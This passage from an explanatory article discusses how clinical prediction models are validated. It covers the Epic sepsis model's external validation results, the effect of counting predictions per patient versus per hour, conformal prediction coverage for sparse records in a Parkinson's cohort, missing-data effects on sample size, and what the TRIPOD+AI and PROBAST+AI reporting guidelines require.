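Hospitals deployed the Epic Sepsis Model, part of a widely used American electronic health record system, before outside researchers had tested it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested the first version on 38,455 hospitalisations and found an AUC of 0.63, well below the developer's figures. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* reports earlier findings that, at standard alert thresholds, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases and 12% of its alerts were correct.

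How the data were recorded could explain part of the gap in two ways. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a researcher who worked on the 2021 validation said that Epic had defined sepsis from billing codes, which the researcher considered imprecise. The model also used antibiotics as predictors, and doctors prescribe them when they already suspect an infection.

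In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the second version on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, each of which had tuned it on its own past patients. The new version did better than the old one at all four, but its performance varied. The table gives the score at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. The last column is a recalculation that counts the excluded cases as missed.

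| Health system | AUC | Alert threshold for 60% | Sepsis cases excluded | Share caught if excluded cases count as missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 30.1% | 42% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 15.4% | 51% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 9.8% | 54% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20.0% | 48% |

The excluded patients met the criteria for sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available. The developer advises against using scores from that hour without the count because the scores vary too much. The test therefore leaves out patients with one pattern of missing data, and how many it leaves out depends on how quickly each hospital runs blood tests. Counting these patients as missed is harsh, since a warning could hardly have come before their sepsis, but a hospital should know that up to 30% of its cases may have no usable score.

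The thresholds also differ greatly even after local tuning. If Michigan used Emory's threshold of 37, it would catch fewer than 60% of its cases. The hospitals had different patients, so slow blood tests cannot explain all the variation. Sepsis began later in the stay at the two tertiary centres, where it is harder to predict.

#### The unit of the test

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the result depends on what counts as one prediction. The study tested the second Epic model, without local tuning, on 31,951 hospitalisations near Boston. The AUC was 0.86 when each hospitalisation had one score, but 0.62 when the test used the scores staff would have seen hour by hour and checked whether sepsis followed within eight hours. At the chosen threshold, there were 6 false alerts for every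 true one in the first analysis and 24 in the second.

The first analysis used each patient's highest score, taken from the eight hours before sepsis for patients who developed it and from the whole stay for everyone else. The predictions tested therefore depended on when sepsis occurred. The analysis also left out earlier false alarms in patients who later developed sepsis. Patients without sepsis typically stayed less than five hours, which left little time for false alarms.

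A merged cohort has a similar problem if the analyst tests the model at every visit. Over four years, Study A supplies 20% of the people in the invented pool but 44% of the visits (8,000 of 18,000), so a model that works well in Study A and badly elsewhere would look better than it is. Testing one prediction per person, at a time chosen without reference to the outcome, avoids this.

### Uncertainty estimates for sparse records

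Conformal prediction could, in principle, show users when a record contains too little information, by giving a list of possible answers instead of one. The analyst sets aside calibration records with known outcomes and chooses a cutoff so that the true answer's predicted probability is at or above it in 90% of them. If the cutoff is 0.2, a new patient's list includes every answer with a predicted probability of at least 0.2. About 90% of lists will contain the true answer if new patients resemble the calibration patients.

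That 90% is an average. If 80% of patients have nearly complete records and lists that are right 95% of the time, while the other 20% have sparse records and lists that are right 70% of the time, the overall coverage is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%. The method meets its target even though its lists are wrong for 30% of the patients with sparse records, whose predictions are the least certain.

*Uncertainty aware prediction from incomplete clinical records* (Bi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the Canadian Open Parkinson Network. Of the 3,434 participants, 2,853 had Parkinson's disease, 171 had atypical parkinsonism (related disorders with similar symptoms) and 410 were healthy. The typical participant's record was 75.6% empty. A model that gave each participant a single diagnosis was right 89.3% of the time, compared with 83.1% for always answering "Parkinson's disease". It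 identified only 10.3% of the participants with atypical parkinsonism.

Conformal lists of possible diagnoses, with a separate cutoff for each diagnosis, contained the recorded diagnosis 93.4% of the time and averaged 1.8 diagnoses. For people with atypical parkinsonism, the lists contained the recorded diagnosis 98.1% of the time. Combining the lists from 21 analyses with different models and assumptions about missing data raised overall coverage to about 99%, but lengthened the lists to an average of 2.3 diagnoses.

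Bi and colleagues then divided the records into four groups by how much useful information was missing. One rule, which lengthened short lists when a mistake would be serious, covered 90.65% of healthy participants' records overall, but only 401 of 495 (81.0%) in the group with the least information. The figures imply 97% coverage across the other groups, so the overall figure hid a large shortfall in this one. The broader combined lists covered all 495 records, but 96.5% of those lists contained all three diagnoses, which accurately reflected the uncertainty but didn't help a doctor choose.

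Healthy participants typically had 92.4% of their entries missing, compared with 72.1% for those with Parkinson's disease. The amount of missing data therefore helped indicate the diagnosis, but it would not do so in a clinic that examined everyone equally. Bi and colleagues tested on participants in the same network, so the coverage may not hold elsewhere.

Setting a separate cutoff for each missingness group would correct a shortfall like this one, but it requires enough calibration records in each group. With 50 records and a target of 90%, the true coverage typically differs from the target by about four points. In a merged cohort, all the records with a given missingness pattern may come from one study. Another common method trains several copies of a network and treats their disagreement as uncertainty. This fails if the copies learn the same shortcut. For example, five copies that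 all associate a missing biomarker with Study B could agree on a 5% risk for a patient whose true risk is 20%.

### How missing data raise the sample size

Performance can also fall short when a model is trained on too few patients. Standard formulas for the minimum sample size assume that every patient has data for every predictor. Martin, Bladon and colleagues (2026), in *Incorporating Missing Data Considerations into Sample Size Calculations*, tested that assumption in 240 simulated settings, with ten predictors and an outcome in 20% of patients. The standard formula gave a minimum of 897 patients, which was expected to produce an average calibration slope of 0.9. A slope below 1 means that high predictions are too high and low ones too low.

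With complete data, the slope was close to 0.9, and 53% of the simulated models had a slope between 0.9 and 1.1. When 40% to 60% of patients lacked at least one value, fewer than 40% of the models fell in that range. At 60%, even with multiple imputation, matching the complete-data result required twice the standard sample size. LASSO, a method that shrinks a model's weights, corrected the average slope but did not make individual models much more reliable.

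As a rough rule, Martin and colleagues suggest dividing the standard sample size by the share of patients with complete data. If 40% of patients have a gap, a standard sample size of 897 becomes about 1,500. They prefer simulating the planned study, including its expected gaps and the method for filling them. For a model of deaths in intensive care with 21 parameters, the standard formula gave 2,836 patients, but fewer than 45% of the models simulated at that size had an acceptable slope. Doubling the sample to 5,672 patients raised this to more than 70% for every method of handling the gaps except discarding incomplete records.

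The rule gives a multiplier of 2.5 for the invented pool, where 60% of people have no biomarker value. But recruiting more people into Study B would add no biomarker values, and recruiting more into Study A would not show how the biomarker behaves in the general population. The simulations covered logistic regression in a single population, and Martin and colleagues leave clustered data and repeated measurements to future work. A neural network trained on a merged cohort is likely to need more people and more studies that measured each variable.

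### What reporting guidelines ask

Authors who follow TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 checklist for papers about prediction models, should explain how they handled missing data and why they left any data out. They should also report how much data is missing, for each data source where relevant, and how users should deal with unavailable inputs once the model is in use. Reviewers using PROBAST+AI, a 2025 tool for judging the quality of such studies, assess whether the analysis dealt appropriately with participants who had missing data. An older checklist for systematic reviews, *Critical Appraisal and Data Extraction for Systematic Reviews of Prediction Modelling Studies* (2014), lists different ways of measuring the same predictor as another possible source of bias.

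For a merged cohort, the breakdown by source matters most. "60% of biomarker values missing" could mean that three studies each lost some samples or that one study never measured the biomarker, and these cases need different methods. A useful table would give each study's number of people and events, visit schedule, entry rule and share of people with each variable. TRIPOD+AI covers what authors report, not how they test the model, so a paper can follow every item and still base its main claim on a random split.
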